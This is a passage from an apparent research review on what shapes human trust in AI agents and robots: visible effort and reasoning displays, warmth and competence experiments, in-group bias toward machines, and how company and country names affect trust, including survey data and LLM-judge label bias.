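The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions. In the chatbot experiment, the question closest to a rating of accuracy was the one about trust in the information. The delay made the chatbot seem more thoughtful but had no detectable effect on that trust.

Some chatbots display text that represents their thinking while the user waits. *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of such displays, found that participants commonly took the time spent thinking as a sign of effort. When the chatbot was giving emotional support, they felt that it was pausing to understand their needs. When it was giving expert advice, they described it as working to produce a good suggestion, and the displays led them to report more trust in the chatbot and more acceptance of its suggestions. This finding connects effort to trust more directly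 than the experiment with delays does, but it relies on participants' own accounts of their reactions. Participants also had text to read while they waited, so the wait alone may not explain those reactions.

The content of what people read during the wait can persuade them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether an AI's answers were correct. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Participants who saw a summary of the reasoning judged 58.5 per cent of the answers to be correct, and 43.6 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest among people who saw an explanation of both the merits and the faults of an answer. A two-sided explanation shows at least as much work as a one-sided one, so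 the amount of visible work can't account for the whole effect.

### Attentive robots and well-meaning partners

Experiments on warmth most clearly contradict the idea that people judge machines only by results. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students each search outdoors with a robotic dog for cubes hidden in an area 30 metres square. The cubes carried the key to a coded message, and the student and the dog took turns to search. A researcher hidden in a nearby building controlled the dog.

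For half the students, the dog was competent and found cubes that helped with the code. For the others, it found only one useful cube and otherwise the wrong ones or none. The researchers also varied how attentive it was. An attentive dog followed the student around, ran and hopped when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. An inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react.

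Each student then worked through nine visual puzzles with the dog, choosing the missing piece of a pattern in each. Before the student answered, the dog recommended an answer by standing next to it. The dog was right about the three easiest puzzles but wrong about five of the harder ones. The researchers counted how often students chose the dog's wrong answers, so the count measures reliance as well as trust.

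If the dog had searched well, its attentiveness made no difference to how often students followed its bad advice. If it had searched badly, students followed the attentive dog's advice more often than the inattentive one's, and about as often as others followed a competent dog's. The difference in following advice was only just statistically significant, but answers to a trust questionnaire showed the same pattern much more clearly. In interviews, 68 per cent of those who had worked with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30 per cent of those whose dog was neither attentive nor competent.

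The students' answers and choices both show that they trusted the two poor searchers differently, so they weren't judging the dog only by its results. But the researchers had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, which may have made the students readier to excuse it. An overseer might be less forgiving if the supplier had described the agent as finished.

In the experiment, students rated the attentive dog 6.8 for warmth on a 9-point scale and the inattentive one 3.4, but nobody asked them how hard each dog had tried. Effort may still have had some effect. One student said the dog "was trying its best" and compared its mistakes to their own. The attentive dog was also more active, trotting along during the student's turn while the inattentive dog stayed where it was, and some students may have taken this for keenness. To separate the effects of warmth and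 effort, Manor and colleagues would have needed a dog that searched long and hard but ignored the student.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied warmth more simply, by describing it. They gave 400 people in the US ten tokens each, worth a penny apiece, and paired them with either a human or an AI agent. Participants could send their partner any number of tokens. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner then decided how much to give back, so sending more tokens meant taking a bigger risk on the partner.

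A warm partner was one who "wants what's best for you", while the other kind was an "opponent" who wanted what was best for themselves. A competent partner had a skill rating of 10 out of 10 in the game, and an incompetent one had a 1.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that warmth mattered more when the partner was an AI than when it was human, the opposite of what they had expected. Participants sent a warm partner about 6.3 tokens whether it was a human or an AI, but they sent a self-interested human 4.85 tokens and a self-interested AI only 3.47. Competence made a smaller difference, 5.56 tokens against 4.89 on average. The researchers had expected it to matter more for AI partners, but there was no clear sign that it mattered more for either kind.

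The game makes warmth important because a participant gets money back only if the partner chooses to return it. It's unclear what skill would add, since a skilled but selfish player would presumably keep everything. Good intentions without skill are much less useful in most work that people give to AI agents. The result is still relevant to an overseer who suspects that an agent is pursuing an aim of its own, because participants judged self-interest more harshly in an AI than in a person.

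Warmth in this game has little to do with effort, since a self-interested partner might also work very hard. Participants learned from the description whose interests the partner cared about, but not how hard it would work for them.

A computer game described in *A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (2018) comes a little closer. Eighty German students took turns with a computer partner to place blocks in a puzzle similar to Tetris. A competent partner put its blocks in the best places and an incompetent one in the worst. Each round had an easy block worth 5 points and an awkward one worth 10, and the student suggested which one the partner should take. An unselfish partner accepted any suggestion, but a selfish one took only the 10-point block. The unselfish but incompetent partner was meant to represent an agent that wants to cooperate and fails.

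Afterwards, each student could give the computer up to four tokens, which doubled in value if given away. Students saw the unselfish partner as warmer, and this warmth statistically accounted for the link between its unselfishness and how much they gave. But a partner that takes the less valuable block gives up points without doing extra work, so this again measures generosity more than effort.

Trust researchers distinguish between whether an agent has certain abilities ("can-do") and whether it will use them for the person who depends on it ("will-do"). Both experiments are about "will-do". An agent can fail on this side because it pursues a different goal, as the selfish partners did. It can also fail because it makes too little effort, like an agent that carefully reviews the first forty contracts in a folder but skims the last ten, and gains nothing by it. In routine work, overseers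 may well meet low effort more often than selfishness, but neither experiment included it.

### Work that seems to take no effort

People may also start by assuming that AI works without much effort. Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad (2025), in *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion*, studied why people see products and services labelled as AI-made differently from identical ones they think a human made. This is partly because people attribute less effort and creativity to AI's work.

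If people judge machines by effort too, the effort heuristic can count against a machine even when its work is good. Suppose an agent summarizes a contract accurately in eight seconds, and a junior lawyer takes a day to write an identical summary. An overseer who judges by effort would think less of the agent's version. Participants in the poem and painting experiments had to be told how long a work took before they could mark it down for lack of effort, but the words "made by AI" may be enough to suggest that a work took no time.

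It isn't clear how much of people's lower opinion of AI work comes from a belief that it took less effort. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports experiments in which readers rated stories lower if they thought AI had been involved. The researchers measured several possible reasons, including perceived effort, and found that perceived authenticity best explained the ratings. In some experiments, they told readers that a person had written the story using AI as a tool, and readers judged these stories as harshly as ones they thought AI had written alone. If a lack of effort had been the main objection, the person's involvement should have raised the ratings, unless readers assumed the person had done very little.

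Judgements of stories may also poorly predict judgements of office work. A reader may value a novelist's labour for its own sake, as part of what makes the book worth reading, but someone who needs accounts reconciled has less reason to care whether the work was hard.

The penalty for AI work may be fading. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found that people noticed whether a source was human or AI, but that this didn't systematically change how they evaluated it. An overseer who works with AI agents every day might similarly stop marking their output down for being quick. Differences between agents could still sway that overseer, for instance if one pauses before answering and shows pages of working while another returns only the result.

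## The view that group membership changes how performance is read

An overseer can explain the same behavior differently in two agents because one belongs to the overseer's own side. Suppose a software company tests its own coding agent against a rival's, and each fails one task in five. A manager might blame unclear instructions for the company's agent's failures and a lack of coding ability for the rival's. If the rival's agent then passes a hard test, the manager might attribute the success to extra computing time.

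In-group bias is the tendency to favour one's own group, and intergroup attribution is the way people explain what different groups do. People typically credit their own group's success to ability and blame its failure on bad luck or circumstances. They attribute another group's success to luck, an easy task or unusual effort, and its failure to a lack of ability. Because ability is more stable than luck, an observer who explains results this way will expect the in-group to do well next time and the out-group to do badly, even if their records are identical.

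Seeming to try hard can help or hurt an agent's reputation. People can mention effort to be kind about a friend who failed, but they can also credit a rival's success to effort to avoid calling the rival talented. So even if group identity makes an agent seem to try harder, people won't necessarily trust it more.

### How strong the evidence is among people

Even trivial group distinctions can produce in-group bias. In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted people into groups by criteria such as which of two painters they preferred, then asked them to share out rewards among anonymous members. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* explains that participants favoured their own group even when this reduced the two groups' total reward.

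Later work has confirmed that people favour their own group, though often only modestly. Across experiments on cooperation, the average standardised difference between how people treat in-group and out-group members is 0.32, which is small to medium. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more motivated to trust and cooperate with their own group than to harm the other one, and that concern for reputation made them cooperate more with both groups. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) found that people also cooperated more with members of their own nation.

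The evidence on explanations is less direct. Mullen and Riordan's *Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings* combined studies of how people explain real-life successes and failures. People's tendency to take credit for success and disown failure was moderate when the explanation was ability, but small when it was effort, difficulty or luck. The tendency was stronger when people explained their team's result than when they explained their own. Later research found that athletes attributed their team's successes to the team and its failures to outside causes, with a standardised difference of 0.63, although publication bias may have inflated this figure.

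These athletes explained their own team's results without comparing them with a rival's, so the studies support only half of the pattern. Their explanations may also have been correct, since a team that trains hard and usually wins has good reason to think a defeat was bad luck.

### Being harder on one's own side

People sometimes judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. The usual explanation is that a bad member damages the group's image, and that rejecting them repairs it. *The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019) cites a bargaining experiment in which people punished unfairness more severely when it came from their own group.

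The effect may not be as well established as textbooks often suggest. In *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023) tested for it in six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. In one, Americans read that either American or Australian basketball fans had started a fight with the other group at the 2016 Olympics. In another, French participants judged a dogmatic person who was either French or Belgian. The average difference between judgements of in-group and out-group offenders was −0.01, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.06. The researchers note that many earlier experiments were small, including one with 28 people split between two groups, and that small samples tend to exaggerate effects.

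The offenders in these six experiments were aggressive, prejudiced or arrogant, and none was simply bad at a job. The results therefore don't rule out a black sheep effect for a robot that performs poorly, but they mean that the research on humans lends little support to a small robot experiment.

### Two identical robots with different labels

Steain and colleagues tested the black sheep effect on robots. They asked first-year psychology students at Western Sydney University to play a computer version of the shell game with two humanoid robots of the same model. The screen showed a white circle under one of several cups, the cups moved for four seconds, and the student said where the circle had ended up. The experimenter told the students that "Psyc Bot" ran an algorithm by psychologists at their own university, while "Eng Bot" ran one by engineers at the University of Cape Town in South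 Africa. In reality, a hidden researcher controlled both robots.

When a robot disagreed with a student, it suggested a different cup, and the student could switch or keep the original answer. Steain and colleagues measured trust as the share of disagreements in which students switched, though this is closer to a measure of reliance.

Their first experiment, with 18 students, found that the labels were enough to create a preference. Students chose Psyc Bot 33 times out of 45 when asked which robot should restart the game after a break. Fifteen of the 18 picked it for a further task, and on average they placed their chairs 14 cm closer to it. But they didn't take its advice significantly more often than Eng Bot's.

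Agreement between the robots had a much larger effect than the labels. Students switched 54 per cent of the time when both robots suggested the same alternative, and never when the robots suggested different ones. With 18 people, the experiment could have missed a modest preference for Psyc Bot's advice, but it shows that people can like one agent better without relying on it much more.

In the second experiment, 72 students played with one robot at a time, so the robots couldn't outvote them. The competent robot was right in 90 per cent of rounds and the less competent one in 70 per cent. The researchers also varied the robots' warmth through posture and gaze (a cold robot, for example, crossed its arms and looked away), but this had no detectable effect.

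Students switched to Eng Bot's answer less often when it was the weaker robot. Competence made no significant difference for Psyc Bot. The ratings seemed to show the opposite bias. When competence was low, students rated Psyc Bot below Eng Bot for intelligence, trustworthiness, warmth and how well it could see, and they sat farther from it. Steain and colleagues interpreted this as a black sheep effect.

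A student could, in principle, rate an in-group agent harshly and still rely on it. A low rating doesn't affect the student's score, and it lets a psychology student disown a robot that makes psychologists look bad. Switching answers does affect the score, and a student who still assumes that their own university's algorithm is basically sound may keep using it. Employees who complain about their company's software but never try a competitor's do something similar. If overseers behave like this, their complaints about an in-house agent are a poor guide to whether they are checking its work.

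However, the design makes this interpretation doubtful. In every condition, one robot was strong and the other weak, so students who sat closer to Eng Bot when Psyc Bot was weak may simply have preferred the better player. Testing for a black sheep effect would require comparing a weak Psyc Bot with a weak Eng Bot, and no student met both.

The published averages for seating distance allow a rough comparison between students. The table assumes equal numbers of students in each condition, and two of its figures (Psyc Bot when strong and Eng Bot when weak) are back-calculated from the overall averages.

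| Average distance from the robot | Strong robot | Weak robot |
|---|---|---|
| Psyc Bot (in-group) | 147 cm | 151 cm |
| Eng Bot (out-group) | 134 cm | 144 cm |

Students sat about 7 cm farther from a weak Psyc Bot than from a weak Eng Bot, a gap that chance could easily produce with 36 students in each group. They also sat about 13 cm farther from a strong Psyc Bot than from a strong Eng Bot, although people who favour their own group should be drawn to an in-group robot that plays well. This reverses the preference in the first experiment, and it's not clear why. The analysis of the ratings also compared the two robots each student met, so it probably has the same problem.

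The finding about advice also doesn't establish that competence mattered more for Eng Bot than for Psyc Bot. Competence had a significant effect for Eng Bot and not for Psyc Bot, but Steain and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the two effects differed. They also write in their summary that students trusted Psyc Bot more than Eng Bot when competence was high and less when it was low, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that Psyc Bot's competence had no significant effect.

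Students also never learned which answers were right. They saw their score halfway through and at the end, but not who had won or lost each round, and most of the weak robot's mistakes came in hard rounds, where students were least able to spot them. They could see, however, that a weak robot disagreed with them more often. As Steain and colleagues acknowledge, students may have seen it as a dissenter rather than a bad player.

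Overseers can easily be in the same position. An overseer who can't check an agent's answers can only compare them with their own, so a good agent will look wrong whenever the overseer is mistaken. Group identity could then affect whether the overseer sees a disagreement as a useful second opinion or a malfunction.

The labels may also have conveyed more than group membership. The experimenter said Psyc Bot's algorithm drew on research into how vision works, and a psychology student might reasonably think this is a good way to follow a moving cup. The researchers didn't check whether students felt any attachment to their university or their subject. So if students did give Psyc Bot's advice more credit, they may have been trusting its method rather than favoring their own group.

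### Seeming more committed

Steain and colleagues didn't ask students how hard the robots were trying. The closest evidence that group identity changes perceived effort comes from *Forging Productive Human-Robot Partnerships Through Task Training*, by Stiber, Gao and colleagues. In an online experiment with 62 people, they found that a training exercise with no social content, done before the main task, could help make a robot part of a participant's in-group. The robot then made errors in the main task, errors in a side task, or no errors.

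Participants saw an in-group robot as a better and more committed teammate than an out-group robot, even though the two behaved identically. They were also more tolerant of bad outcomes when they worked with the in-group robot.

Commitment can mean working hard, but it can also mean loyalty, which is closer to warmth. Still, it concerns motivation more than skill, and the robots' behaviour gave participants no reason to think that one was more committed than another. If overseers read logs in the same way, they could see forty failed attempts as persistent when their own company's agent made them and as aimless when an outside agent did.

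Tolerating a bad outcome can mean blaming the robot less, feeling less annoyed or being willing to continue with it. Only the last would directly affect a decision to keep an agent. The training exercise may also have made the robot more familiar, and people may forgive a familiar machine without thinking of it as one of their group. The sample of 62 participants is also small for an experiment with six combinations of group and error.

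The result conflicts with the black sheep effect, which should make people less tolerant of an in-group robot's failures. The problems with the shell-game ratings are one reason to give more weight to Stiber and colleagues here. The kind of failure may also matter, because people could forgive a teammate's errors but still resent a teammate who contradicts them. A weak Psyc Bot repeatedly told students that they were wrong, whereas a robot that makes mistakes in a shared task needn't challenge anybody.

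People sometimes feel that a robot is on their team merely because it is nearby. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants worked with a red robot and a blue one that were almost identical, and could call either to help read QR codes. Fourteen of the 22 participants said they chose mainly by which robot was closer, which is sensible if one wants help quickly. But some also described the nearer robot as part of the team, and one found the blue robot more dependable to begin with.

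Being close could also count against a robot, as participants found it more aggravating when a robot right beside them said it was unavailable. This is a little like the black sheep effect, because people seem to expect more of a robot they regard as a teammate, but they may just have been irritated at having to wait for the other robot.

To test whether intergroup attribution applies to machines, researchers would need to ask people why an agent had succeeded or failed. Jia, Wu and Sundar came fairly close to this in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards they told a randomly chosen group of the students that they had come first out of 74 players, and told the rest that they had come 68th.

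Winners and losers didn't differ significantly in how much they attributed the outcome to the app or to themselves, although the difference in self-attribution was close to significant. The experiment was far too small to rule out a real effect. It also had no app from a rival group, and participants judged whether the app had acted deliberately, not whether it was capable or had tried hard. So researchers have barely tested whether people attribute an in-group agent's success to ability and an out-group agent's success to effort or luck.

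### Favouritism without a track record

In some experiments, participants can't see how well an individual robot or AI system performs, so any difference in how they treat it must come from something else. Sun, Xu and Xu (2024), in *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, ran two such experiments with 160 people each, one in a laboratory in China and the other online in the United States. Both used a trust game, as Samson and Zaleskiewicz did. The AI partner was either in the participant's group or in an out-group, and was either humanlike or not.

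In both countries, participants trusted in-group partners more than out-group ones, and humanlike partners more than others. In the American experiment, emotional connection statistically explained part of this trust. Sun and colleagues registered their plans in advance and found the same main effects in both countries, so this is some of the better evidence that group identity affects trust in AI.

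This kind of game mainly tests whether people expect their partner to share, so the result isn't evidence that they think an in-group AI is more competent. The role of emotional connection also suggests that participants were responding to a feeling of closeness, which an overseer could have while still judging an agent's work accurately.

Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, studied how people treat robots on their own team when handing out something unpleasant. Eighty-one students in New Mexico were placed in teams of two people and two robots, and the teams competed to guess the prices of items such as household goods. After each round, a member of the winning team chose how loud a blast of noise each player would receive. The experimenter had told the students that the robots heard much as people do and disliked the noise about as much.

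Participants gave softer blasts of noise to their own team's robots than to the humans on the other team. They did so whether the robots were humanoids that greeted them in English or wheeled discs that only beeped. Participants also treated humans better than robots overall, but a player's team had a much larger effect than whether the player was human.

The rules forced participants to take sides to some extent. They could use each volume only once per round, so they had to give somebody the loudest blast even if they would rather have spared everyone. Participants also showed a strong preference in their choices but almost no preference in one attitude rating, which averaged 5.64 out of 7 for their own robots and 5.57 for the opposing humans. In the shell game, by contrast, students seemed to be harsher in their ratings than in their choices.

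Fraune also asked participants how useful it was to work with each player, which is closer to a judgement of competence. Participants could see each team's average guess but not who had guessed what, and their own team won exactly half of the rounds, so they had no evidence that their teammates were better at the game. They still rated their teammates as more useful than their opponents. They also rated the humanoid robots on their own team, but not the disc-shaped ones, as more useful than the humans on the other team.

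This suggests that people may use group identity to judge performance when they lack information about it. An overseer who sees only the combined output of several agents might likewise assume that the in-house agent produced the best part. But teammates' guesses in this game supposedly counted towards the participant's score, so teammates were useful in that sense, and some participants may have had this in mind when they answered.

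People's feelings about a robot can also change as soon as it switches teams. De Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, ran four experiments with 361 people in all. In the two that included robots, participants played a reaction-speed game with human and robot players, and the researchers reshuffled the teams every ten rounds. Participants felt better when teammates won, worse when teammates lost, and more pleased when opponents lost than when teammates lost.

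This bias was about as strong for robots as for humans. The same robot was sometimes a teammate and sometimes an opponent, so the robot's qualities can't explain the bias. Self-interest can explain some of it, though, because teammates won and lost points together, so a participant who was happy for a winning teammate had also just won.

### Small samples and invented groups

Most of these experiments are small, but the evidence is stronger because researchers found some preference for in-group machines in several countries and with very different methods. However, they mostly found that people like these machines more, trust them with money or spare them from harm. Only the second shell-game experiment and the task-training study varied both how well a robot performed and which group it belonged to. These two studies had 134 participants in total, and their results conflict on whether people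 are more forgiving of an in-group robot. The view that group identity changes how people interpret the same performance is therefore plausible but has little direct support.

Artificial groups could make the effect look larger than it would be in a workplace. If two robots are identical except for a label, participants have little else to judge them by, and some may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. An overseer with six months of an agent's results has much better evidence and may pay the label little attention. The minimal group experiments may have a related problem, since a 2025 paper by Deschrijver and Ramsey, cited in *Group bias and discrimination*, reports that people divide resources unequally even when there are no groups.

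Artificial groups could also make the effect look smaller. People have little loyalty to a team they joined ten minutes ago, and De Jong and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly with their team were more biased. A manager who spent a year building an agent, or who recommended buying it, has far more reason to excuse its failures than a student given a coloured armband in an experiment. But the manager may also have more to lose if a fault goes unnoticed, and so more reason to look for faults early.

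Real groups also have reputations, and people don't always think their own group is the most capable. In *Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries* (2026), 12,339 people saw Western Europeans as more competent than people of their own nation. Someone with that stereotype might feel more loyal to an agent built at home but expect a foreign one to work better. Experiments with armbands and invented teams can't show whether loyalty or expected quality will matter more when the name of a real company or country evokes both.

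## Company and country names as a source of trust

A company's name can affect an overseer's trust in two ways. It can summarise past performance, since someone who found three of a company's models reliable has some reason to expect the same of the fourth. It can also signal group identity, when people trust an agent because it comes from their own country or from a company they feel loyal to. Only past performance is evidence of competence, but people can give the same survey answer for either reason.

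Researchers could tell them apart by showing people identical output under different names and then revealing which answers were right. Suppose an overseer expects 90 per cent of answers to be correct under one name and 60 per cent under another, and gives each expectation as much weight as ten checked answers. The overseer then checks 40 answers from each agent and finds 32 correct both times. Combining these results with the initial expectations gives 41 out of 50 (82 per cent) for the first agent and 38 out of 50 (76 per cent) for the second, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 6.

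Suppose an agent from an overseer's home country and one from abroad each make eight mistakes. An overseer who treats the country's name as a sign of group membership has less reason to start trusting the two equally, and might excuse the home agent's mistakes but not the foreign agent's. But a difference in trust that shrinks slowly could also mean that the overseer sincerely expects more from agents with that name. To distinguish these explanations, researchers should pay participants for accurate estimates of each agent's accuracy and separately let them choose an agent. Someone who thinks the two are equally accurate but still picks the home agent is basing the choice on something other than competence.

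### What people tell pollsters

Surveys can't separate the two uses of a name, but they show how much trust differs between names. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents polling by Morning Consult, which asks people whether they trust each brand to do the right thing. Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The table gives percentages of US adults in March and April 2026.

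| Brand | Trust | No opinion | Distrust | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38 | 47 | 15 | +23 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 44 | 23 | +9 |
| Meta AI | 38 | 32 | 30 | +8 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 73 | 9 | +8 |

Meta AI and Anthropic have the same net trust for different reasons. Most people have a view of Meta AI, split almost evenly between trust and distrust, while nearly three quarters have no view of Anthropic. Meta AI is also the only brand that most people who don't use AI have an opinion about, probably because they know Facebook. Their opinion can't be based on experience with the company's AI.

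A company's fame is a poor guide to how much users like its assistant. In a YouGov survey described in RBC-Ukraine's *Не ChatGPT*, Anthropic's Claude had a net satisfaction score of 56.2 among people who had tried it, ahead of Gemini at 46.5 and ChatGPT at 46.0. Claude may benefit from attracting people who chose it deliberately, whereas ChatGPT draws a wider crowd, some of whom will be disappointed.

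Trust also differs greatly between countries. In Laughlin's data, ChatGPT's net trust is 80.4 in Nigeria and 72.5 in India, but 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada. The United States ranks 21st of 28 countries even though ChatGPT is an American product, which suggests that belonging is not the main reason for trust. The exact ranking means little, however, because people in some countries may give more positive answers in surveys.

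In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First, respondents trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Although this seems to conflict with the previous result, both can be true, because an American can distrust AI in general and distrust foreign AI even more.

The same poll shows that people can think a country's AI is good without trusting it. In 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled, which did not include China, respondents tended to rank China above the United States in AI capability. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports a net trust of −8 for Chinese models, compared with +16 for American models and +22 for Japanese ones. Concern about data may explain some of the distrust, since more than three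 quarters of respondents wanted their data to stay in their own country. Most respondents who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

A company's good reputation in one business may help it in another. Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, ahead of Panasonic and Toyota, and Laughlin argues that this gives Gemini an advantage there. Americans seem less willing to extend their trust from one business to another. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in which 54 per cent trusted Google most for online search. Only 10 per cent trusted it most to develop AI responsibly, though this was the highest figure for any company, and 59 per cent chose none of the eight companies or were unsure. Their caution is reasonable, because a good search engine is weak evidence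 about how a company develops AI agents.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) compares trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT, an American one. It draws on an early 2025 survey of 405 people in mainland China who had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. Participants rated each model from 1 to 5 for cognitive trust (competence and reliability) and affective trust (emotional closeness and good will). They also reported their institutional trust, meaning how much they trusted the government to manage AI.

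"Low" and "high" in the table mean one standard deviation below and above the average level of institutional trust.

| Kind of trust | Institutional trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Everyone | 3.58 | 3.50 | +0.08 |
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
| Affective | Everyone | 3.44 | 3.18 | +0.26 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
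| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

DeepSeek's overall lead could reflect the product, since it may handle Chinese better and users in China need a workaround to reach ChatGPT. But quality alone can't easily explain why the lead depends on institutional trust, because people who trust the government use the same DeepSeek as people who don't. Different uses might explain some of this dependence, since someone who often asks about politics may find DeepSeek less helpful and also trust the government less.

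The measure of affective trust also covers more than feelings. One question asked whether participants would share their work progress and emotional state with the model, and their answers could depend on who else might read what they shared.

*Which AI do you trust?*, in Melbourne Asia Review, describes interviews with 20 AI users in Shanghai, who used country names in very different ways. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools. A high school teacher chose the Chinese chatbot Doubao for preparing lessons because it felt like "supporting our own team", even if the performance was similar. For this teacher, the country name was clearly a sign of group membership.

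An office worker had a more practical reason. She wanted her data to stay in China because she would know how to seek legal protection there if something went wrong, but she wouldn't know whom to call about a leak in the United States.

A graduate student normally used DeepSeek because she worried ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. When she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. She used the name to guess which government could see what she wrote, and neither past performance nor group identity explains her choice. An overseer who gives an agent confidential client records has a similar reason to care where its maker keeps data, however accurate the agent is.

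A country name can also be good evidence about what an agent will refuse to discuss. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* explains that a 2023 law requires Chinese generative AI services to "uphold core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image. The rules cover all Chinese generative AI tools, including ones an overseer has never tried. When a lawyer in Shanghai asked about the Chinese government's shortcomings, Chinese models gave stock answers, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms. An overseer can learn little from these rules about whether a model can find a bug in a payroll program.

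Many people seem to make this kind of distinction between topics. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies in which consumers were more likely to adopt content from a domestic AI when it was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign country. If loyalty explained the preference, it should appear for both topics. The researchers attribute it to a belief that domestic AI is more capable on domestic matters. The preference weakened when a foreign AI had made an effort to adapt to the local market. This belief about competence can be wrong, as the lawyer's experience shows.

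### The same model under two names

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came closer to separating the two uses of a name. They told 403 American adults they would talk to a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants gave their opinion on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid, and the chatbot argued against that opinion for three rounds.

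Before the conversation, participants rated their trust in the chatbot's competence ("functionality trust") and in its benevolence and integrity ("human-like trust"). The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect, and made no detectable difference to functionality trust. So participants apparently thought the Chinese chatbot would work just as well but had less confidence in its intentions.

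The chatbot's stated name and country didn't detectably change how much it persuaded people. The average opinion moved from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's side. Participants who thought the chatbot was Chinese conceded points and argued back about as much as the others. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name and country, so the result isn't due to people missing the label.

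The experiment could have missed a small effect on persuasion. Liu and colleagues tested whether any difference was smaller than 0.28 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the one on human-like trust would have counted as practically zero. But a separate statistical comparison favoured no effect by about 12 to 1.

Persuasion also differs from the reliance that matters to an overseer. Participants debated opinions, which have no correct answer, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. They never learned whether the chatbot's factual claims were right. The company names were invented, so participants could infer a nationality from them but not a track record. Someone who has used DeepSeek or ChatGPT for work and seen it fail might react more strongly to the name.

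*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with 1,601 Americans, in which the label named no company. The label did not make the messages less persuasive. Together with Liu and colleagues' result, this suggests that people can notice where an argument comes from and still be persuaded by it.

Researchers have put real company names on identical text, but with AI models as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chose between texts that the three had written. Gemini preferred its own text 45.3 per cent of the time when the texts had no labels. That share fell to 11.32 per cent when the text was labelled Gemini and rose to 51.35 per cent when it was labelled Claude. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional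 Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found a similar problem with research proposals, where the label changed AI judges' scores but the real author made no significant difference.

These results matter to an overseer who has one AI model grade the work of others, because the grader may be responding to the names. Hiding names from the grader would remove this cue. The results aren't evidence about human psychology.

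*An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026) describes a registered study, with results not yet reported, that could measure how much money people will give up to employ an AI from their own group. The researchers plan to have 600 participants act as employers and divide tasks between two workers, one of them always a human from the participant's own group. The other is sometimes an AI, which may share the participant's political leaning or taste in paintings. Participants see how much each worker earns them per task, and the rates vary over 22 rounds. Since they already know how productive each worker is, a worker's group gives them no further information about competence. If they give up earnings to employ an AI from their own group, shared identity is a likely reason. However, the design uses political parties and painters instead of company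 names, and it doesn't test whether participants excuse an AI's mistakes.

### A safety label and an unfamiliar brand

Evidence about a product could also change what people think of its maker. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested this with 100 German speakers and 16 invented brands of smart fridges and voice assistants. Most products had a traffic-light label showing how well they met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI, with green for well and red for poorly. The others had no label. Participants rated each product and, at the end, each brand from its logo.

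Better labels increased participants' trust in a product, their acceptance of it, their intention to use it and the price they said they would pay for it. But the labels didn't affect ratings of the brands. The data were about 25 times more likely if the labels had no effect on these ratings than if they had one.

The experiment is limited evidence that people keep their opinions of products and brands separate. Participants saw each invented logo with its product only once and rated all 16 later, so they may have forgotten which brand had the red light. Pfeuffer also notes that a single pairing rarely changes how people feel about a brand. People might well think less of a well-known company if its products repeatedly received red labels.

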